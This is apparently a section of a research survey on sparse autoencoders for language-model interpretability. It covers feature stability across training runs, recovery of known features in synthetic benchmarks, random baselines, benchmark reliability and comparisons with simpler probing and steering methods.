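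Matched features with high cosine similarity seem to share a meaning. Song and colleagues had a language model describe both features in a matched pair, then rate from 1 to 10 how similar the descriptions were. Pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and those below 0.11 averaged 1.7. The model rated only 20 pairs in each similarity range.

A low PW-MCC may mean that the dictionary is too large. In a synthetic experiment with 80 true features, TopK SAEs with 160 features recovered the true features well, with an average similarity of 0.95, but the PW-MCC between runs was only 0.77. Song and colleagues attribute the gap to selection ambiguity, in which several learned features resemble the same true feature about equally well and each run learns a different set of them. The comparison with the true features also uses only the best 80 learned features, while PW-MCC uses all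 160.

### The effects of *k* and SAE type

Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared between training runs only if matching by encoder direction and matching by decoder direction gave the same counterpart, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both. In SAEs with 32,768 features trained on Pythia-160M, 42% of features met this standard. The shared percentage fell when they increased the width or *k* and rose when they trained for longer.

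Among nine SAEs for Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in each one had no counterpart in any of the other eight. This share was levelling off as the number of SAEs grew, so some features would probably remain unique however many runs were compared.

Gerasimov and colleagues trained their 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2 small, with 16,384 features and *k* = 64. They call a feature stable if its reappearance rate is at least 95% and unstable if it is at most 5%. They found that 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable, with an average reappearance rate of about 75%. The table compares these SAEs with others of the same width.

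| SAE type | Active features | Explained variance | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |

Raising *k* from 32 to 80 increased explained variance by four percentage points but reduced the share of stable features by 12 points. The JumpReLU SAE matched the explained variance of the *k* = 80 SAE, and its share of stable features was ten points higher, although it used more active features per input. The ReLU SAE was by far the most stable and had the worst reconstruction.

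Lim and colleagues saw a much sharper drop on Pythia-70M, using SAEs with 8,192 features. The share of features that recurred in both of two other runs was 64% at *k* = 64, 56% at *k* = 128 and 3.4% at *k* = 256. At *k* = 256, only 21.4% of the features were live, meaning they fired at least 100 times in 1.3 million tokens. Dead features explain only part of the drop, because just 16% of the live features recurred. A likely contributor is that 256 is half the dimension of this model's activations. With that many active features, reconstruction only weakly constrains which directions the SAE learns.

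The studies disagree about whether ReLU SAEs are more stable than TopK SAEs. Paulo and Belrose also found that they are, even at the same sparsity. But Song and colleagues measured a PW-MCC of 0.47 for ReLU SAEs on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.82 for TopK. Their ReLU SAEs had many features that rarely or never fired, and PW-MCC counts these features. Gerasimov and colleagues used AuxK to revive dead features, which may account for much of the difference. Song and colleagues also chose each type's sparsity separately, so they didn't compare the two at the same L0.

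A small *k* usually makes features more stable, but stable features can still be wrong. A low *k* produces features that mix correlated concepts, and these mixtures can also recur because the correlations are the same in every run. In a synthetic test with eight true features active on each input, Song and colleagues found that TopK SAEs recovered the true features best at *k* = 8, and that setting *k* below eight did more harm than setting it above eight. They warn that a high PW-MCC combined with poor reconstruction may mean *k* is too low.

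### Stable features in wider dictionaries

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared SAE widths of 16,384, 32,768 and 65,536 at three layers in each of three language models. The table shows the narrowest and widest SAEs at four of these nine layers. The numbers of stable features were calculated from their share.

| Model and layer | Stable share, narrow | Stable share, wide | Stable features, narrow | Stable features, wide |
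|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 33.9% | 38.7% | 5,600 | 25,400 |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 44.7% | 43.2% | 7,300 | 28,300 |
| Pythia-160M, layer 7 | 51.3% | 31.6% | 8,400 | 20,700 |
| Gemma-2-2B, layer 12 | 56.3% | 48.2% | 9,200 | 31,600 |

Widening the SAE lowered the share of stable features at seven of the nine layers, which agrees with Paulo and Belrose, but raised their number at all nine, by a factor of between 2.5 and 6. The count does not show whether the additional stable features represent new concepts or variants of old ones. SAE stitching can help distinguish the two.

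As width increased, the share of unstable features fell at four layers and rose at five, with no clear pattern. The largest rise was at layer 7 of Pythia-160M, from 6% to 47%, which the paper doesn't explain. The paper also doesn't state *k* for this comparison, and its figures for the narrow SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 differ from those in its main results, so these numbers are better evidence of the direction of change than of its size.

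### What unstable features do

Unstable features fire less often than stable ones, on 0.18% of tokens on average compared with 0.44%. To compare their importance, Gerasimov and colleagues switched off a random set of stable features, then a random set of unstable features four times as large. At those average rates, the unstable set would fire about 1.6 times as often in total. Even so, removing it did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the language model's next-token predictions, partly because stable features are more likely to activate very strongly.

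Automatic descriptions of stable and unstable features also differ. The word "substring" appears in 39% of descriptions for unstable features and 11% for stable ones, while "phrase" appears in 4% for unstable features and 32% for stable ones. A typical unstable feature responds to words starting with "Tor", and a typical stable one responds to the phrase "so as to". GPT-5 correctly classified 88 of 100 features as stable or unstable from their descriptions alone.

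A convincing description is weak evidence that a feature will recur. One of Paulo and Belrose's features responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description predicted its activity well, with a score of 0.865, but its similarity to its counterpart in another SAE was only 0.10.

### Different features in the same subspace

Two SAEs can represent the same part of the activation space without sharing any features there. Suppose a concept varies in three dimensions, and the first SAE represents it with six features, pointing in the positive and negative directions along each axis. The second SAE uses the positive and negative versions of

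(2, −1, 2)/3, (2, 2, −1)/3 and (−1, 2, 2)/3

These three directions are also at right angles to each other. Both SAEs cover the same space, and either can reconstruct every point exactly with at most three active features. But the highest similarity between a feature in one SAE and a feature in the other is 2/3, which is below 0.7, so the reappearance rate is zero for all six features.

Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in their GPT-2 SAEs. Unstable features filled about 500 of the 768 dimensions of activation space, compared with about 620 for an equal number of stable ones. The main directions among one run's unstable features also approximated the unstable features in other runs well. A classifier trained to recognise unstable features from their decoder directions in one run worked almost as well on another, which suggests that a feature's stability depends partly on its direction.

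However, a random 500-dimensional subspace would contain about 65% of a typical direction's squared length, so some overlap between runs is inevitable. The classifier is better evidence because random overlap wouldn't help it identify unstable features in a new run.

A synthetic experiment shows that a shared subspace is enough to cause instability. Of the 100 true features in 32 dimensions, 20 lay in a single plane and 80 pointed in generic directions. Each activation was the sum of eight true features. TopK SAEs trained from different seeds recovered the 80 generic features almost perfectly in every run. The features they learned for the other 20 had a reappearance rate of about 25% and matched the true features poorly, but they covered similar subspaces from run to run.

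Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way of dividing up activation space, not a list of the features that the model truly uses. On this view, the instability is not necessarily an error, because different runs can produce different divisions that work equally well. This fits the three-dimensional example, where nothing in the data favours either set of axes if the points are spread evenly in all directions.

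The data can favour one set, though. If most of the points lay along the original axes, the first SAE would usually need one active feature and the second would need three, so a sparsity penalty would favour the first. Song and colleagues prove more generally that two TopK SAEs must learn the same dictionary, apart from the order and scale of the features, if both reconstruct the data perfectly and the data cover enough combinations of features. No SAE for a language model reconstructs perfectly, so the proof doesn't guarantee stability in practice, but it shows that having more features than dimensions doesn't by itself make several dictionaries equally valid.

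The experiment with 20 true features in a plane also weakens the objection, because those features generated the data and the SAEs failed to find them. The instability there reflected errors in the individual features, even though the subspace was roughly right. Nobody knows which case applies to a language model, and Gerasimov and colleagues do not claim that every unstable feature comes from a shared subspace.

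Song and colleagues reply that even if the division into features is only a useful one, it is more useful when the features are stable. Both views have similar practical consequences. If the choice of axes is arbitrary, a claim about one unstable feature is about an arbitrary axis, so a researcher should study the whole subspace.

### Predicting stability from one run

Retraining a very wide SAE several times may take too much compute. Lim and colleagues therefore tried to predict from a single SAE which features would recur. They used six statistics, such as how often a feature fires and how much the error rises when it is switched off.

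The classifier separated stable from unstable features with an AUROC of 0.869 at *k* = 64, compared with 0.610 for firing frequency alone. Both figures are somewhat inflated because the test left out features that recurred in only one of the two other runs, which are probably the hardest to classify.

The best single predictor of recurrence, with an AUROC of 0.816, was neighbour crowding, a feature's average cosine similarity with its ten nearest neighbours in the same dictionary. Features in crowded regions were more likely to recur. Lim and colleagues had expected the opposite, because they thought crowding would make runs more likely to learn different directions.

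Matched features fired on the same tokens, with a median correlation of 0.90, while the second-closest feature showed almost no correlation. Agreement was highest in the most crowded regions. The matches therefore seem real, rather than a result of the other dictionary having many directions near crowded features.

This result is compatible with the finding that unstable features fill fewer dimensions. That finding is about the space a whole group of features covers, while this result is about each feature's ten nearest neighbours, and a group can lie in relatively few dimensions without its members having close neighbours.

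The classifier also worked on other models. After training on Pythia-70M, it scored 0.846 on Pythia-160M, compared with 0.852 for a classifier trained on Pythia-160M's own features. On GPT-2 small it scored 0.772 when the researchers rescaled the statistics to suit that model, but 0.414, worse than guessing, when they didn't. The classifier also transferred poorly between SAEs at very different points in training. Anyone using it on a new model should check it against at least one retrained SAE.

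### Making dictionaries more repeatable

One remedy is to train several SAEs and keep the features that recur. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features from several runs, removed near-duplicates and measured how often each remaining feature recurred. They then initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 features that recurred most often and trained it for about 2 million tokens. It explained essentially the same amount of variance as an ordinary SAE given the same extra training. An SAE initialized with the features that recurred least often did worse than one initialized with random weights.

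The pooled SAE did slightly better than an ordinary one on two benchmark measures and slightly worse on two others. For example, its average explanation score rose from 0.818 to 0.850, while a score for removing unwanted associations fell from 0.269 to 0.258. Pooling multiplies the compute needed for training. It also favours features that are already common across runs, so it may discard the rare ones that people widen dictionaries to find. During the extra training, some features moved towards directions that recur less often, which suggests that such directions can help with reconstruction.

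Another approach, HierarchicalTopK, restricts the solutions that a single run can reach by training one dictionary to reconstruct activations at several values of *k* at once. In the GPT-2 comparison at *k* = 64, it raised the stable share from 52.2% to 71.6% but lowered explained variance from 89.2% to 87.6%.

Ordered dictionaries use a nested loss like that of Matryoshka SAEs, but with many more dictionary sizes. Gerasimov and colleagues cite work reporting that this method improves consistency. However, Matryoshka SAEs were less consistent than TopK SAEs in Song and colleagues' tests on Pythia-160M, with a PW-MCC of 0.63 compared with 0.82. Using a Matryoshka SAE to reduce absorption may therefore make features somewhat less stable across seeds.

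Archetypal SAEs tie the dictionary to the data by constraining each feature to be a combination of real activations. The method comes from research on image models. Gerasimov and colleagues could not get competitive reconstruction from it on text, and Choi and colleagues left it out of their comparison because they could not get stable enough results.

ConSDL, the method that Choi and colleagues propose, removes the encoder. An ordinary encoder computes the code in one pass, and the resulting errors affect how training updates the dictionary. ConSDL improves the code for each input before every update:

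1. Hold the dictionary fixed and search for the non-negative code that minimises reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The search takes 30 steps.
2. Keep the selected features and readjust their values without the penalty, which corrects the shrinkage that L1 causes.
3. Update the dictionary to reduce the reconstruction error, with an added penalty when features that are active together point in very similar directions.

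Choi and colleagues compared ConSDL with six types of SAE on two language models and two image models, using three widths and three levels of L0. Changing the seed also changed the order of the training data. The table shows averages for ConSDL and four of the other types. Direction consistency is the average similarity of matched decoder directions, and code consistency is the average correlation between matched features' values on the same inputs. MP-SAE selects its active features one at a time, with each reducing the error left by the previous ones.

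| Method | Direction consistency | Code consistency | Usable atom fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| TopK | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.99 |
| Matryoshka | 0.53 | 0.51 | 1.00 |
| MP-SAE | 0.82 | 0.49 | 0.76 |
| ConSDL | 0.84 | 0.78 | 1.00 |

ConSDL's direction consistency is only slightly higher than MP-SAE's, and on Pythia-160M it is slightly lower than the best alternative's. ConSDL has a larger advantage in code consistency, because its matched features also respond to inputs in similar ways. Its reconstruction is similar to that of the other methods.

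The usable atom fraction matters because duplicates can inflate consistency. When Choi and colleagues trained ConSDL on an image model without the penalty for similar directions, direction consistency was 0.85. It fell to 0.78, the same score as the full method, once they removed the duplicates. A comparison of seed stability should remove near-duplicates first.

Because of the extra search, training ConSDL takes more compute than training an SAE with an ordinary encoder. The comparison used four small models and dictionaries of at most 12,288 features, so ConSDL's advantage with 65,536 or more features is unknown.

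### Stable features that miss and sensitive ones that don't recur

A feature can have high seed stability and low sensitivity, or the reverse. The feature for words starting with S that missed "short" is probably stable but has gaps. Absorption makes the code sparser whatever the random seed, so training favors similar gaps each time an SAE is retrained.

The opposite happens in the three-dimensional example. A feature along the first axis fires whenever the activation has a positive component in that direction. If paraphrases preserve that component, the feature has perfect sensitivity, but its reappearance rate is zero because the other SAE uses different axes.

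The ranking of SAE types can also change with the test. ReLU SAEs had the most stable features in Gerasimov and colleagues' comparison but the lowest sensitivity in Tian and colleagues' tests on Gemma-2-2B. Training length may also affect stability and sensitivity in opposite ways. On GPT-2 small, the share of stable features kept rising between 10 million and 10 billion training tokens, whereas Huang and colleagues saw the sensitivity of rare features fall between 200,000 and 10 million. These ranges meet only at 10 million tokens, so confirming the opposite effects would require a study that measured both properties throughout training.

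Agreement between runs can't show whether a feature misses inputs it should fire on. Matched features tend to fire on the same tokens, so if one fails to fire on a paraphrase, its counterpart probably does too. Averages from separate tests of stability and sensitivity also can't show how many features have both properties. If 60% of a dictionary's features are stable and 60% are sensitive, the share with both properties could be anywhere from 20% to 60%. Finding the actual share requires running both tests on the same features.

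## Checking against known features, random baselines and practical tasks

A feature can fire on every paraphrase and reappear in every training run without matching a real concept. To check for a match, researchers train SAEs on synthetic data whose true features they chose, compare ordinary SAEs with partly random ones, and test whether features help with practical tasks.

### Synthetic data with known features

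Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, generated data from 3,200 true features that pointed in random directions in a 100-dimensional space. Each feature switched on independently of the others, and about 20 were active per input on average. In one version of the data, every feature had the same frequency, and in the other, frequencies ranged from about three inputs in a million to 6% of inputs, because concepts in language vary widely in frequency. Each SAE had 3,200 features and a target L0 of 20, so its width and sparsity matched the data.

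Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, built a larger generator with 16,384 true features in 768 dimensions. It produces each activation as follows:

1. Draw a random number for each feature from a normal distribution, with weak correlations between features.
2. Switch a feature on if its number exceeds a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The most common feature fires on up to 40% of inputs and the rarest on 0.05%.
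3. Apply a hierarchy, in which 10,880 of the features form 128 family trees. Switch off any child whose parent is off. If several children of one parent are on, keep one at random.
4. Give each remaining feature a strength, usually around 4 to 5, and scale each child's strength by its parent's.
5. Multiply each active feature's direction by its strength, then add the results and a constant vector.

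On average, 34 true features are active. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with only 4,096 features on these data, because SAEs trained on language models probably also have fewer features than the model has concepts.

### Recovery compared with explained variance

For each true feature, Korznikov and colleagues found the SAE feature with the most similar decoder direction.

| | TopK | BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka |
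|---|---|---|
| True features recovered, equal frequencies | 99.9% | Almost none |
| True features recovered, varied frequencies | 43% | 7–9% |
| Explained variance, varied frequencies | 71% | 71% |

When the true features were equally frequent, the BatchTopK SAE closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 (similarity above 0.8), although it explained about two-thirds of the variance. When their frequencies varied, all four SAE types explained the same share of the variance, even though TopK found about five times as many true features as the others.

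The SAEs missed mostly rare features. In these data, the rarer half of the true features accounts for less than 1% of all firings, so an SAE can miss that entire half with hardly any increase in reconstruction error. Reconstruction error is therefore a particularly poor measure of whether a wider dictionary has found more rare features.

Korznikov and colleagues attribute TopK's success to its strict limit on how many features can be active for each input, which leaves fewer alternative solutions for training to reach. They doubt that the advantage carries over to language models, where TopK did no better than the other types of autoencoder against their random baselines.

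In SynthSAEBench, Matryoshka SAEs recovered the true features best but had poor explained variance. MP-SAEs, which select active features one at a time, had the highest explained variance but poor recovery. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reduced the number of dimensions so that the true features overlapped more, the MP-SAE's explained variance rose while its recovery fell, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to lower its error.

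No SAE detected the true features very accurately. The best average F1 score was about 0.88, compared with 0.974 for linear probes trained directly on the activations. The probes had an advantage because they learned from labels and used a threshold tuned for each feature. Still, their scores show that the activations contained enough information to identify the true features almost perfectly.

Raising L0 increased recall and lowered precision. Recall here is sensitivity measured against the true feature, so this result supports Tian and colleagues in their disagreement with Huang and colleagues over L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso didn't test TopK SAEs, so the result doesn't settle that disagreement.

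Neither study varied dictionary width, so neither shows whether a wider SAE recovers more true features. The evidence on *k* suggests the answer could depend on the data. When Korznikov and colleagues ran their four SAE types on SynthSAEBench, raising *k* from 20 to 100 increased the average similarity between true features and their closest matches in every type, from 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK. But Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment by Chen and colleagues, with 128 true features, in which a TopK SAE's recovery fell from 98.4% at *k* = 20 to 23.4% at *k* = 50.

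A useful next experiment would be to train SAEs with 2,048 to 16,384 features on SynthSAEBench and count how many common and how many rare true features each one recovers. Training at the recommended width takes 15 to 20 minutes on one H100 GPU, so the experiment would need little compute.

### How closely synthetic data resemble a language model

Korznikov and colleagues argue that more realistic data would only make recovery harder, because their true features have no correlations. That isn't certain, because their data are also unusually crowded. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate the overlap between a typical feature and its closest neighbour as

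√(ln N / D)

where *N* is the number of true features and *D* the number of dimensions. This gives 0.28 for Korznikov and colleagues' data and 0.11 for SynthSAEBench. It gives 0.09 for a billion features in the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B. The formula runs somewhat low (the actual value for SynthSAEBench is about 0.15), but the comparison suggests that the smaller generator has much more interference than a language model would. TopK's near-perfect recovery with equal frequencies shows that the problem is solvable, though perhaps harder than the real one.

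SynthSAEBench is also easier because even its rarest features fire once in 2,000 inputs, so it can't test the far rarer concepts that very wide dictionaries, such as Anthropic's, are meant to capture.

The best evidence for SynthSAEBench's realism is that it reproduces several patterns from language models, such as the strong task scores and weak reconstruction of Matryoshka SAEs. Researchers already knew these patterns when they built the benchmark, so the agreement is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody knows the right number of features or how correlated they should be, and that some concepts may not be single directions. They present the benchmark as a minimum test, because an SAE that fails when the SAE's assumptions hold exactly is unlikely to succeed on a real model.

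This argument is more useful for rejecting an SAE than for ranking several. Korznikov and colleagues ranked Matryoshka SAEs last for recovery on SynthSAEBench, whereas Chanin and Garriga-Alonso ranked them first. The two papers used different recovery measures and training settings, either of which could change the order.

Small changes to a generator can also reverse a ranking. Xiao and Wilson (2026) found this in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, using 16 true features in eight dimensions. They compared training on stretched data, in which some directions were up to 100 times as long as others, with training after undoing the stretch. Undoing the stretch raised the recovery score from 0.50 to 0.84 when they generated the features before stretching, but lowered it from 0.84 to 0.48 when they generated the features directly in the stretched space. A synthetic comparison of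 widths should therefore use several generators.

### SAEs with random parts

On real activations, where the true features are unknown, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with three partly random versions:

- A frozen decoder keeps its random directions throughout training, while the encoder learns when to use them.
- A frozen encoder keeps its random directions, while the thresholds and the decoder learn.
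- A soft-frozen decoder can adjust its directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

If a score measures whether an SAE has learned real concepts, a fully trained SAE should score much higher than a random baseline. The table shows BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features and an L0 of 160, trained on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B.

| | Explained variance | Probing, one feature | Probing, five features | Causal editing |
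|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

The probing scores are the accuracy of a classifier that identifies a property of the text, such as its language or topic, from the most relevant features. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test, RAVEL, replaces some of the feature values for one word with those for another. For example, an edit should make the model output Japan as the country Paris is in, but still output French as the language spoken there. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

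The soft-frozen version also had an average explanation score of 0.88, compared with 0.90 for the trained SAE. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that their baselines match trained SAEs, so these scores aren't enough to show that an SAE has learned meaningful features.

No single baseline matched the trained SAE on every measure. The frozen decoder came closest on probing, and the soft-frozen decoder came closest on editing. Across models, layers and SAE types, the trained SAE's advantage was statistically significant in all 30 comparisons of explained variance, 21 of 30 comparisons of one-feature probing and 20 of 30 comparisons of editing. Each comparison used only three training runs, so a non-significant difference is weak evidence that the trained SAE and the baseline perform equally well.

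The editing score also has a high floor. An SAE whose edits changed nothing would score about 0.5, because it would fail to make the intended change but preserve every other fact. On Llama-3-8B, one frozen SAE explained none of the variance but scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the trained SAE. The test could barely distinguish a working SAE from a broken one at that layer, so a similar score there is little evidence that a baseline is as good as the trained SAE.

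Finally, the soft-frozen decoder is less random than its name suggests, because its features can still move well toward a concept during training. In 2,304 dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the direction of any given concept. A feature can therefore keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting direction and still reach 0.6 with the concept, since 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The "short" feature in the first-letter test had a similarity of only 0.12 with the letter S, but that was enough to affect the model's spelling.

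Two results favour Korznikov and colleagues' interpretation. When they raised the minimum similarity to 0.95, which limits a feature's similarity with the concept to about 0.31, the one-feature probing score fell only from 0.659 to 0.637 and the editing score from 0.728 to 0.681. Ordinary training also reaches most of its final explained variance before the feature directions have moved far. In one JumpReLU SAE, explained variance was 0.80 after 5% of training and 0.86 at the end.

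SAE features may work in groups, in which case testing them individually would miss what they have learned. Korznikov and colleagues reply to this defence that their best baselines were only 3% to 8% behind trained SAEs when a probe could use five features. But on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, five-feature probing separated trained SAEs from random ones better than one-feature probing did. The gap with five features was 0.052, about three times its standard error, while the gap with one feature was less than twice its standard error.

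These baselines are especially relevant to width because probing selects the best features from the whole dictionary. Some random features will happen to be useful, and a larger dictionary has more to choose from. If the usefulness of independent random features followed a normal distribution, the best of 16,384 would be about 4.0 standard deviations above the average and the best of 65,536 about 4.3. This gain from a fourfold widening is small, but so are many reported gains. Korznikov and colleagues kept width at 32 times the activation dimension, so they didn't measure this effect. Anyone comparing widths can measure it by training a frozen-decoder SAE at each width.

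### SAEs trained on random networks

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, replacing the weights of Pythia models with random numbers and training TopK SAEs on the resulting activations. In the larger models, the SAEs' explanation scores and explained variance were often similar to those for the trained model, even though the random networks had learned nothing from text. In a control where every token received fresh random noise, explanation scores were close to chance.

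The result held on Pythia-160M for widths from 12,288 to 98,304. A good average explanation score for a wide SAE is therefore not evidence that its features reflect anything the language model learned.

Trained and random networks do differ in some cases, though. At the smallest model size, 70 million parameters, random networks scored noticeably lower than trained ones. Bricken and colleagues also found that explanation scores distinguished trained from random single-layer networks. Another study that Heap and colleagues cite found that SAEs extracted far more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones.

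A likely reason for the high scores is that text is already sparse, since any passage uses only a few of the possible words. Suppose an input *x* is a sum of a few directions, x = Dz, where most entries of *z* are zero. Multiplying it by a random matrix *W* gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new, but the same few entries of *z* are active. An SAE can therefore find features for particular words in a random network. Those features track something in the text, so their explanation scores are not wrong, but the scores don't show that the language model has learned a concept. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random networks can make their inputs sparser, but did not determine which effect matters more.

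A measure that did separate the two kinds of network was token entropy. If pₜ is token *t*'s share of a feature's activation over its strongest examples, the entropy is

H = −Σ pₜ ln pₜ

A feature that fires on one token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally often on eight tokens has an entropy of 2.08. In trained models, average entropy rose in later layers, as expected if features became more abstract. In random networks, it didn't rise in this way and was usually lower. The noise control also had high entropy, so the measure is useful only alongside an explanation score.

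Heap and colleagues argue that an average explanation score can be high whether the features respond to single words or to abstract concepts, though they don't claim that SAEs learn nothing from trained models. In a comparison of widths, plotting entropy against explanation score for the added features would show whether most of them are just well-explained single-word detectors.

### Which task scores are reliable

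*SAEBench* (2025) is a widely used suite of tests by Karvonen, Rager and colleagues. It includes probing, explanation scores, RAVEL editing, absorption and the removal of unwanted knowledge. Two further tests switch off features and measure the effect on classifiers:

- Spurious correlation removal (SCR) trains a deliberately biased classifier, for example on data in which all the doctors are men. It then switches off the features most associated with gender and measures how much of the bias disappears.
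- Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) trains a classifier for each of several related categories, such as professions. It switches off the features that matter most for one category and measures whether that classifier suffers more than the others.

In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) ran the tests five times on the same 65,000-feature Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the tests' random seed. If *s* is the standard deviation of the scores, the scores of two SAEs tested once each must differ by about 3.93*s* for the difference to be reliable at the 95% level.

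| Test | Average score | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|
| Probing on 113 datasets, five features | 0.800 | 0.008 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, five features | 0.852 | 0.012 |
| Probing on 5 datasets, one feature | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| Explanation score | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL editing | 0.706 | 0.004 |
| SCR, 10 features switched off | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 features switched off | 0.094 | 0.083 |

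For TPP, the smallest reliable difference is almost as large as the score itself. These thresholds cover only noise from the test. To include noise from training, Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka SAE designs with three seeds each. Only 7 of 34 scores clearly separated the designs: four measures of reconstruction, probing on 113 datasets with one or five features, and RAVEL editing. On several other scores, each seed gave a different best design. Comparing two widths therefore requires several training runs per width, unless the difference is large.

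SCR and TPP failed more basic checks. With 500 features switched off, both scores fell during training, which would imply that training makes SAEs worse. Chanin also tested SAEs on SynthSAEBench data and built a perfect one from the true features. With 10 features switched off, SCR ranked the perfect SAE below 11 of 35 trained ones. With 500, SCR's rank correlation with true-feature recovery was −0.64, so better SAEs tended to score lower. TPP with 10 features had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.03). Chanin recommends against using either test.

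One-feature probing did much better, with a correlation of 0.70 when the target was a common true feature. But probing with 16 features also reached a ceiling, as nearly every trained SAE exceeded 99% accuracy on these targets even though the average similarity between their features and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

Chanin's rule that a quality score shouldn't fall during training would also count against the paraphrase test, because Huang and colleagues saw its scores fall with training. Sensitivity can still be useful as a measure of one property rather than of overall quality.

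Bussmann and colleagues found that Matryoshka SAEs cope better with added width than other types. Given the audit, any part of that finding that rests on SCR or TPP needs checking with a more reliable test. The MP-SAEs in SynthSAEBench independently support the broader conclusion that reconstruction doesn't predict task performance across SAE types.

### SAEs compared with simpler methods

An SAE that reliably improves on a benchmark may still do worse than a simpler method. Chanin reports that Kantamneni and colleagues (2025) found SAE-based probes did worse than ordinary logistic regression on the activations when training data were scarce, labels contained errors, or test data differed from the training data. Wu and colleagues (2025) found that steering a model's output with SAE features worked less well than either prompting the model or adding the difference between the average activations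 for two kinds of text. A team at Google DeepMind reported similarly negative results on a safety-related task and reduced the priority of its SAE research.

Lamsiyah and colleagues discuss a 2026 benchmark that tested methods for making a model answer in a chosen language. Using differences between average activations scored 84.5, while using differences between average SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

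Some results favour SAEs. Gallifant and colleagues (2025) found that classifiers using SAE features beat a baseline that used the last token's activation. But the apparent advantage of SAE probes shrank when Kantamneni and colleagues added a baseline that combined activations from all the tokens. Lamsiyah and colleagues caution that the choice of baseline may not explain the whole disagreement, because the studies also differed in other ways. Other successes depend on extra information. One 2026 method edited SAE features to fix answers that irrelevant documents had disrupted, but it needed the correct answer to choose the edit.

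The prompt can matter as much as the method. In a study of sentiment classification on Gemma-2-2B, an SAE-based intervention raised the F1 score by 37 points with one prompt and by 3 points with another, so testing a single prompt could be very misleading about an SAE's value.

Comparisons with simpler methods don't show whether a wider SAE would close the gap. To find out, one can run the same task with a trained SAE at both widths, a frozen-decoder SAE at each width, and a linear probe. The table gives invented accuracies for such a test.

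| | Width 16,384 | Width 65,536 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained SAE, one feature | 76% | 79% |
| Frozen-decoder SAE, one feature | 70% | 72% |
| Linear probe on the activations | 90% | 90% |

Widening the SAE adds three points, but two of them also appear with random directions. The wider SAE is still 11 points behind the probe, so someone with labelled data for this task has little reason to train either SAE.

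A supervised probe needs labelled examples, so it can't be trained when nobody knows in advance which concept to look for. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider SAEs most worthwhile when researchers can reuse one detailed set of features across many questions or discover concepts they hadn't thought to label. Discovery is also the best practical argument for a wide dictionary, since it offers more candidate features. Accuracy on known labels can't measure this benefit. A fairer test would give researchers SAEs of different widths and count the previously unknown concepts they find that hold up on new text.
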